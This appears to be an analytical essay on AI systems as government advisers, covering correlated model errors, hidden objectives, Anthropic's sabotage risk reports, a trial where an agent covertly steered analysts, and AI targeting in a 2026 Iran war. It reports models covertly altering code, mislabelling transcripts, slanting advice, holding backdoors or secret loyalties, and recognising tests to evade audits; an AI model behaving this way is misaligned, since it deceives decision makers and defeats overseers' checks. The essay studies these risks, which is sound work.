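Australia got about 97% of its intelligence on Iraq from partner agencies, according to the Australian Parliament's *The Independence of the Assessments*. In the months before the war, only 22% of reports came from sources with a record of reliability. The main assessment agency received no French or German material on Iraq. Australian analysts were still somewhat more sceptical than their allies, so a different attitude to the same evidence can help a little.

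A Dutch inquiry found that neither of the country's two intelligence services had much information of its own about Iraq. The military service doubted that Iraq could fire banned weapons within 45 minutes, but ministers did not tell parliament. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reports that this scepticism disappeared after the service's head retired in January 2003. Germany and the United States could not confirm each other's claims about mobile germ factories, because both relied on the same informant, known as Curveball.

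Some of the evidence that intelligence services gathered themselves cast doubt on the claims about Iraq's weapons. French companies dominated the uranium trade, and French intelligence doubted the story that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, according to Toward Freedom. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* reports that the CIA secretly approached Iraqi scientists, who denied that the weapons existed. A leader would have learned more by asking each service what evidence it had gathered itself than by counting how many services agreed.

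### What ten advisers are worth

Statisticians can estimate how many independent advisers a group is worth. The correlation of two advisers' errors, written ρ, is 0 if one's errors reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a number, with errors of variance σ² (the average squared error, if they have no constant bias). The error of their average then has variance

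σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of *m* independent advisers would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent advisers. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.7, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Three independent advisers would therefore be better than any number with this correlation.

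The formula assumes that all advisers are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also leaves out constant bias. If every adviser overstates a threat by 20 points on average, so will the group, even if the rest of their errors are independent.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a set with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a set where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

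Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A ministry that bought both to get varied advice would have got nearly the same advice from each.

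Two newer studies calculate effective numbers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked models whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two answers to a prompt was better.

| Study | Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
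|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models, including those three | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same six and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Disagreement was a useful warning, because the majority was right only 63% of the time when any model gave a different answer.

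Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to predict the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. The 0.77 also overstates how many mistakes the models shared. If two good forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of 70 points, even if neither reasoned badly.

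Asking one model many times does not remove its bias. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), repeated estimates by the same model varied independently, so averaging them reduced that variation. But different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so pooling 15 of them barely reduced this error. If their errors had been independent, pooling would have reduced them almost fourfold.

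### Fewer options to choose from

Multiple-choice tests include the right answer among the options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares two versions of the same hard science questions. At least one model was almost always right when the models chose from a list, but sometimes all of them failed when they had to write their own answers. A minister who asks what she could do about a suspected weapons site gives the models no list to choose from, so she may never hear of a good option that none of them proposes.

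Models also tend to propose similar ideas. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Suppose five officials each bring three options to a meeting. The group could have up to 15 options if the officials came up with them independently, but only three if they all asked the same model and got the same answers. In the second case, five people would still appear to have thought about the problem.

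People can make an effort to differ when they benefit from it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people playing coordination games diverged when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models stayed as similar as before.

Inside an organisation, AI may also discourage people from looking for alternatives. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at Serviceplan, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that with AI, a coherent first proposal takes almost no effort to produce but as much work as before to criticise, so rival proposals look like a delay. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* reports a survey for the software company Confluent in which 65% of 200 British executives said decision-making had become less collaborative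 since they adopted AI.

This evidence is indirect. The experiments compare what models write or choose, and the survey records executives' impressions. None of them compares how many options a group considers with and without AI.

### Checking one model with another

Some British business leaders use one AI system to check another, as Woollacott reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (2026). In the survey she describes, 56% of leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

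Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 wrong. The second model challenges the first model's answer whenever the two differ. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the second model questions | 90 | 40 |
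| Wrong answers that it approves | 10 | 60 |
| Right answers that it questions | 90 | 40 |

The check still helps when errors are correlated, because a person who investigates the 80 disputed answers can correct 40 mistakes. But the other 60 mistakes have now passed a second model's check, which may make people less likely to look at them again.

Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that a grader gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked some of their right answers as wrong. A ministry that uses last year's model to check a better new one could underrate the new model for the same reason.

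Adding more models and taking a vote doesn't reliably solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the right answer often lost the vote. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the models' accuracy and what independent models would have achieved.

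Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the models on a small set of questions with trusted answers, to find out which mistakes the models share. Governments have few trusted answers to questions about what foreign leaders intend.

### One adviser for many governments

If many institutions rely on a few models, a single flaw could mislead them all in the same way at once. Suppose ten ministries each have a 10% chance of receiving bad advice. On average, one will receive it, whether they use the same model or ten independent ones. But the chance that all ten receive it is one in ten billion with independent models and 10% if they share a model that gives them all the same answer.

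Sharing a source may not matter much for routine paperwork, but it matters more when mistakes reinforce each other, as when many banks sell the same asset. If the advisers to two rival states both overestimate the other side's hostility, each state might take precautions that the other sees as proof of hostility.

Shared models also give attackers a single target. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt could make every copy of a model fail in the same way, and that the copies' consensus would look reliable.

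Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of the difference probably reflects sound judgement, since all the employers had the same job description and some applicants suited it poorly.

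Shared errors can also be temporary. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which AI agents at first crowded into the same choices. Whether they kept doing so depended on the market's institutions. Prices and capacity can correct a bad choice of freight company within days, but a government that misjudges a rival may act before anything corrects its mistake.

Spiro looked for signs that models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved towards the truth, but Spiro detected no additional movement towards the models' views. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it measured the change only a few months after ChatGPT's launch.

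### Human advisers are trained alike too

The services that agreed about Iraq made their mistake without AI, so replacing human advisers with models does not necessarily reduce independence. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to four to six independent judges on the sentence task, about twice the figure for the nine models. But the test treated those people's majority view as correct, so any mistake most of them shared counted as a right answer. They were also not colleagues in one agency. For both reasons, the gap between models and a real team of analysts may be smaller.

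Others question how much uniformity matters. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting some people out of every opportunity. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers choose. For example, hard questions can make independent models fail together. In Kohli's tests, difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall in accuracy. The cause makes little difference to a leader who relies on a unanimous wrong answer.

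Varying the prompts has so far done little to make the models more independent. When Kohli changed the wording, the order of the possible answers or the randomness of the models' replies, the effective number stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that models given the same style of prompt shared no more errors on their main test than models given different styles.

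Mixing models works better, but it can lower accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group beat those three, 71.3% to 68.0%.

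These experiments gave all the models the same questions and no separate evidence, so they don't show how much independence different data would restore. The Iraq case suggests different data could restore a great deal, since France had its own knowledge of the uranium trade. An agency could give one AI system satellite images of a suspected weapons site and another the intercepted messages, and record both assessments before either system sees the other's. Each would have less information than a system with all the files and would probably be wrong more often, but their agreement would be better evidence than agreement between systems given the same files.

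## Advice slanted on purpose

A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's advice without its users knowing. Sycophancy tilts advice towards what each user already wants, so a hawkish minister and a cautious one get different slants, whereas a model with a hidden objective could push both the same way. It could also give honest advice on every subject except the one its objective concerns.

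### Where a hidden objective could come from

A model's aims may diverge from its developer's during training. For example, the honesty of OpenAI's o3 came to depend on what it believed the grader wanted. In July 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, published simulations in which leading models worked as agents in high-stakes situations. Some models covertly changed code, and some mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabelling resembles slanted advice because anyone who relies on the labels makes decisions based on false information. These were case studies in invented scenarios, so they show that models can do this but not how often they do.

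An adversary may also tamper with a model. If a foreign intelligence service slipped material into the training data, the model might have a backdoor, meaning it would behave normally until a particular subject came up.

Changing the text a model draws on is easier than changing the model itself. The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream media barely cover. The group's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that about 70% of 128 answers from each model repeated contested or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin. The rate is probably much lower for ordinary questions, because more sources compete with those sites. But in a crisis, a minister may well ask about a border region that few newspapers cover.

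An employee or owner of an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve them while it appears to serve its users. They would have advantages over a foreign spy, including access to the training process and perhaps influence over which tests the company runs. Users found the text of a political instruction that somebody at xAI added to Grok, but a loyalty that comes from training leaves no such text to find.

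Organisations can also steer a model openly. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (2026), Jana Lasser asks what would happen if governments guided their staff through the standing instructions of their AI systems. Officials could object to published instructions and voters could judge them, but neither group can do so when the instructions are secret.

At least one person knows about a backdoor or a secret loyalty, whereas perhaps nobody knows about aims that diverged by accident. An ordinary investigation might therefore uncover the backdoor or loyalty through a colleague who talks or a record of who changed the training data.

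### Anthropic's analysis of "decision sabotage"

Anthropic has analysed this danger in a series of public reports. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) listed "decision sabotage within major governments" as the last of nine ways a model could help cause a later catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, gives a fuller account. In this scenario, a model that can shape the information and ideas reaching important decision makers uses that influence to push the government towards actions that give the model more power or serve its other interests. Anthropic thought that frontier AI developers' own use of models posed the greatest sabotage risk, and that governments accounted for most of the rest.

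Anthropic expects that a model slanting its advice on purpose would have to choose what to show leaders and their advisers across many conversations, without making the slant obvious. It gives three reasons to think this is unlikely.

| Anthropic's reason | How strong Anthropic considers it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent aims that would lead it to sabotage decisions | Strong | For government settings, this rests partly on "a few very lightweight assessments" |
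| Governments adopt new technology cautiously and give models limited roles | Moderate | Governments can change this quickly |
| Officials would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations | Weak | Anthropic can monitor much less outside its own offices |

#### Why "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic described the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including sabotage inside the company, as "very low but not negligible." Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model gives the reasons. Earlier Claude models had been widely used without warning signs of a consistent harmful aim. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no such aim either, and Anthropic thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide one from those tests.

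Anthropic's researchers had also tried to create misaligned models deliberately. One misbehaved in some settings but not in others. Models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted to lying when pressed. In another exercise, the researchers gave a model a hidden objective through heavy-handed training, then needed further training to stop it from confessing. This is decent evidence that small accidents in training will not produce a skilled deceiver. It is less reassuring about deliberate training by an adversary or an insider, because the extra training worked.

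The company would not call the risk negligible, because a model might pursue a harmful aim only in rare situations that the tests missed. It also could not rule out that someone had tampered with the training data. By February it had seen no successful backdoor attack of the kind it worried about. But it knew little about how governments used its models, so it was hard to test the models under conditions realistic enough to be confident of catching such an attack.

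The *Sabotage Risk Report* excludes threats in which deliberate harm by humans is central, so the "very low" rating largely doesn't cover a secret loyalty planted by an owner.

Anthropic also listed circumstances that would call its February conclusions into doubt. One was credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relied on any language model heavily enough for it to influence high-stakes decisions. Outsiders might not learn of such reliance for a long time, given how much trouble AlgorithmWatch had finding out what ministers asked their chatbots.

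#### The August report and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, examined the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason without showing its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, the latest full assessment, raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

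In the August report, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that emerges by itself from misalignment that someone engineers, and rates the risk from the engineered kind as low. It considers catastrophic harm less likely from use outside the company than from use inside it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the 2025 pilot report. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating but questioned some of the evidence and arguments behind it. Three METR staff reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call this review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's own report. Reviewers who see only a company's report can check whether its argument holds together, but not whether the evidence is sound. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part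 of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepts that pervasive misalignment is unlikely but doubts that misalignment limited to certain situations is much less dangerous. The trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it or that it has a lot to gain. He also rejects the claim that the list of pathways covers nearly everything that could go wrong. Anthropic relies on noticing bad behaviour, but Mowshowitz points out that it didn't notice its models breaking into real websites during its own tests until it reviewed old records.

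### Trust instead of eloquence

An AI adviser with a hidden objective may not need to be very persuasive. Suppose an official uses an AI system for months to check figures and summarise files, and finds it reliable. She checks its work less and less, as a sensible leader does in Aghion and Tirole's model. When the system gives her a slanted recommendation, she accepts it, as she did the previous 500 answers, because she trusts the system.

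The official's experience is good evidence that the system is competent but poor evidence about its aims. Suppose 1% of such systems have a hidden objective that affects only advice about war. Those systems handle pension figures as well as the honest ones, so 500 good answers about pensions leave the probability of a hidden objective at 1%. The official may feel that she has tested the system thoroughly.

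#### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The best evidence for this argument comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. They estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in an invented cooperative, and recommended whether to expand or close it.

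The analysts faced four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, for which experts could defend either option. They did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

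| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Choices about method that matched the agent's side | 86% (50% by chance) |
| Analysts who repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices | 77% |
| Analysts who mentioned the agent in any of those answers | 15% |

Analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent favoured the other one. Yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

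The agent had much less success when it argued for the final recommendation directly. Its support raised the share of analysts who chose an option by about 17 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. But the sides it took on the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, so the 82% may be too high. If the result holds up, the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the measurements behind it. In the decision about a suspected weapons site, the equivalent would be influencing the assessment step, well before anyone asks the president for approval.

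#### Objections to the argument

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. Many people would reasonably save their effort for questions that have a wrong answer. The agent also gave reasons, and the trial cannot distinguish analysts who found them convincing from analysts who simply went along. An hour is too short to test whether trust builds up over months of useful work. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

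Lasser was not surprised by the result, but she notes that the task was fairly value-neutral and had low stakes. She suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the slant fits their own biases. A president presumably cares a great deal about whether to go to war. But a junior analyst deciding how to count trucks in a satellite image may see the decision as a technical detail, and the president may never hear that there was a choice.

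A further objection is that an adviser risks its reputation each time it slants its advice. If officials catch it once, they may check everything it has written, including its honest work. It therefore has to slant its advice on only a few decisions, and only slightly. This limits the harm it can do, but the limit depends on somebody catching the slant.

### What experiments on persuasion show

In experiments with members of the public, conversations with AI models have changed people's political opinions, sometimes at least as much as arguments from other people did. Models following instructions that users never see can have a similar effect. In the 2024 experiment on dividing extra city money, people moved towards a slanted model's position even when they belonged to the opposite party.

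Neither that experiment nor Anthropic's trial shows that a hidden adviser could reverse a minister's long-held position on taxes. It would probably be easier to determine her answer to a question she had never considered, such as how to measure the cost of a pension bill.

#### From the public to a president

Experiments on the public can show which methods of persuasion work on average and how AI compares with skilled people, but not how much the same methods would influence a head of government. She has staff to argue back and rivals ready to exploit a mistake, but she also has to decide many questions outside her expertise.

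An average effect also tells us little about any one person. A 1-point shift across a population might mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot. Researchers can't randomly assign slanted advisers to presidents and measure whether more wars follow, so they will have to rely on substitutes, such as war games with serving officials.

### How many decisions it takes to find a slant

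Suppose that an honest adviser would recommend a strike in 50% of a set of comparable cases and a slanted one does so in 55%. An auditor who counts recommendations has to distinguish the slant from luck. By the usual standards, she accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest adviser and wants an 80% chance of catching a slanted one. If the honest rate is p₀ and the slanted rate is p₁, the number of cases she needs is approximately

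n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

For 50% and 55%, this gives about 780 cases. Over that many, an honest adviser's rate would typically land within 1.8 points (one standard deviation) of 50%. The auditor therefore raises the alarm only if the rate is more than about 3.5 points away. A slanted adviser's rate would pass 53.5% about four times in five.

| Share of cases in which the slanted adviser recommends a strike | Cases needed to detect it |
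|---|---|
| 51% | About 19,600 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 50 |

A government that faced ten comparable decisions a year would need 78 years to collect 780 of them. Wars and crises are much rarer, and no two are alike. The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows what an honest adviser would recommend. If she has to find out by running a trusted adviser on similar cases, she needs about 1,560 recommendations from each adviser.

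A slant of five percentage points changes only one recommendation in 20, so a slant that is hard to detect also does less damage on average. If an adviser recommended a strike 90% of the time instead of 50%, the slant would be detectable after about a dozen cases. But a government may face fewer than a dozen decisions about war in a generation, and a single slanted recommendation could start a war.

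#### Simulated crises

Auditors therefore have to use invented cases, and software can run thousands of them. They can also use paired tests like those for politicised advice, in which two versions of a case differ in one detail, such as which company would profit from a strike. Paired tests need fewer cases because everything else stays the same.

But the auditor doesn't know what the hidden objective is. If she tests 100 possible slants by the usual standard, she can expect about five false alarms from an honest adviser. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, she needs a stricter threshold for each, which raises the number of cases per slant from 780 to about 1,860. And if the five-point slant appears in only one case in 20 and she can't tell which ones, it adds only a quarter of a point to the overall rate, and she would need more than 300,000 cases to detect it.

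The model may also recognise simulated cases as tests and answer them honestly. If it recognises 80% of them, its slant in the tests shrinks from five points to one, and the auditor needs about 19,600 cases instead of 780. She could still run that many, but if the model recognises every test, no number of cases will reveal the slant. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the tests most when a model is dangerous.

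Realistic cases are hard to invent. A model has probably read about the Iraq estimate, so it could recognise a file about aluminium tubes and a defector with a drinking problem. A government could use its own secret files, which a model is less likely to have seen, but officials may refuse to show them to the company that built the model.

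## AI recommendations in targeting and nuclear crises

In 2026 the US military struck thousands of targets in Iran using AI software that recommends targets but leaves people to order the strikes. On the first day of that war, American missiles hit a primary school. Accounts conflict about the AI's part in this mistake, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. No government is known to have gone through a nuclear crisis with an AI adviser, so the evidence on how AI advice would affect one comes mostly from simulations.

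### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone footage for possible targets. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on one map and lets officers plan and order strikes from the same screen. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*) and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

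CSIS and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe the steps in similar terms.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Combines satellite and drone images, radar, intercepts and documents | Direct the sensors |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible target | Confirm or correct the label |
| List | Sorts possible targets by type and ranks them by importance | Check the intelligence and select targets |
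| Match | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Strike | Passes on the order and shows the result | Give the order |
| Review | Reads damage reports and produces a new list | Decide whether to strike again |

Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets (Defense One, 2026). But the software contributes to every step before the order, much like the adviser in the weapons site example.

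During the Iran campaign, the system's language features ran on Anthropic's model Claude. Such a model can summarise documents, answer an analyst's questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Anthropic's February risk report had said that heavy government reliance on a language model in high-stakes decisions would cast doubt on the report's conclusions. Claude's use in Iran may come close to that level of reliance, though nobody has shown publicly how much it affected any particular strike.

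Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in early 2026 over two limits in their contract, which barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Neither limit seems to have restricted Claude's work in Maven, because a person still ordered each strike.

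#### Faster, but how accurate?

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff.

CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but most of its evidence is about speed. Air Force Times reports that in earlier object-recognition tests, Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The software has improved since then, and the figures don't measure how well an analyst and Maven perform together.

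### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence targets. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes.

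A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers could spend longer than that reviewing each one, because many people worked in parallel and the military had kept some of the sites on its lists for years. But unless the total amount of checking grows with the number of targets, each target gets less of it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that AI let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

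O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. Former officials told him that the software had mostly done what its designers intended. Steven Feldstein, who used to work at the State Department, said that these systems are designed to find as many valuable targets as possible, not to assess whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders confused hitting more targets with winning the war.

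An AI adviser can shape a decision through the questions it answers. A commander who sees a ranked list of missile batteries has a good answer to what can be hit next, and may stop asking whether to hit anything. The software does not force commanders to confuse these questions, however, and generals counted destroyed targets as progress long before AI.

Summers's *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser asks whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser asks whether they should. A lawful strike may still anger an ally or turn a local community against the troops. Summers thinks that before governments finish building AI into this process, they should agree which of these judgements stay with people. He also says that AI "reaches the verdict itself", which is too strong for a system whose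 users pick from a list, though it may be accurate when they always pick the top item.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two missiles struck the building a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

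Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure, and the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and in March Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180.

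The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. A wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). *The New York Times* found satellite images showing three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

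President Trump at first blamed Iran. The United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawks, and in May Cooper told Congress that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the incident with an American attack.

The UN mission found that the school was the intended point of impact. It saw "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), by a lawyer who considers the whole war a crime of aggression, also disputes the mission's legal reasoning. The finding that the school was targeted fits what American officials have said privately, which is that whoever chose the building thought it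 was still part of the base.

#### March: lists compiled by people

On 11 March *The New York Times* reported the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry. Centcom officers had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that labelled the school a military target. Officials had considered whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. They called the mistake a common human error in war. They couldn't yet say why nobody had checked the old data against newer images.

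Other accounts that day were less consistent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person told reporters that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another told them of an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officers had confused the two.

A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists for possible wars. His sources said the compound was probably a "deliberate target", a type that analysts choose long in advance and military lawyers review. AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the day or two before the attack, and if something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish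 whether anyone did.

The American military made a similar mistake without such software in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had checked the target.

#### June: a warning in the wrong tool

In June the *Los Angeles Times* reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the report. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

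That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether Centcom used it for the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

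As with the CIA messages about Curveball, doubt existed inside the government, but the claim was passed on without it. In this case, no official had to play down the doubt, because two computer systems weren't connected.

#### September: too much trust in Maven

In September Bloomberg reported on the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, citing people involved in it. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), those people said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites for the first day, and that some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

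*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, gives more details from Bloomberg's reporting. Some staff had expected Maven to detect that the intelligence on Minab was old or inconsistent, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the site. The headline overstates the article's text, which describes AI as one of three failures that investigators identified.

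Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

#### What nobody outside the inquiry knows

These accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. The officials who cleared AI of blame in March were mainly explaining the source of the false label, which people had entered in the database years earlier. The September report is mostly about why nobody caught it. Even if the software had nothing to do with the original error, it could have made the error harder to stop.

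The Pentagon says Maven does not select targets by itself, while Bloomberg's sources say it recommended this one. Both can be true, since a recommendation leaves the selection to someone else. But several facts would change how much blame the AI deserves:

- whether Maven ranked the site or just carried it over from an existing list
- whether image-recognition software ever examined a recent picture of the building
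- whether a language model summarised any document about it
- how long the last reviewer spent on it, and what the screen showed
- whether a slower process would have kept the school on the list, as in Belgrade

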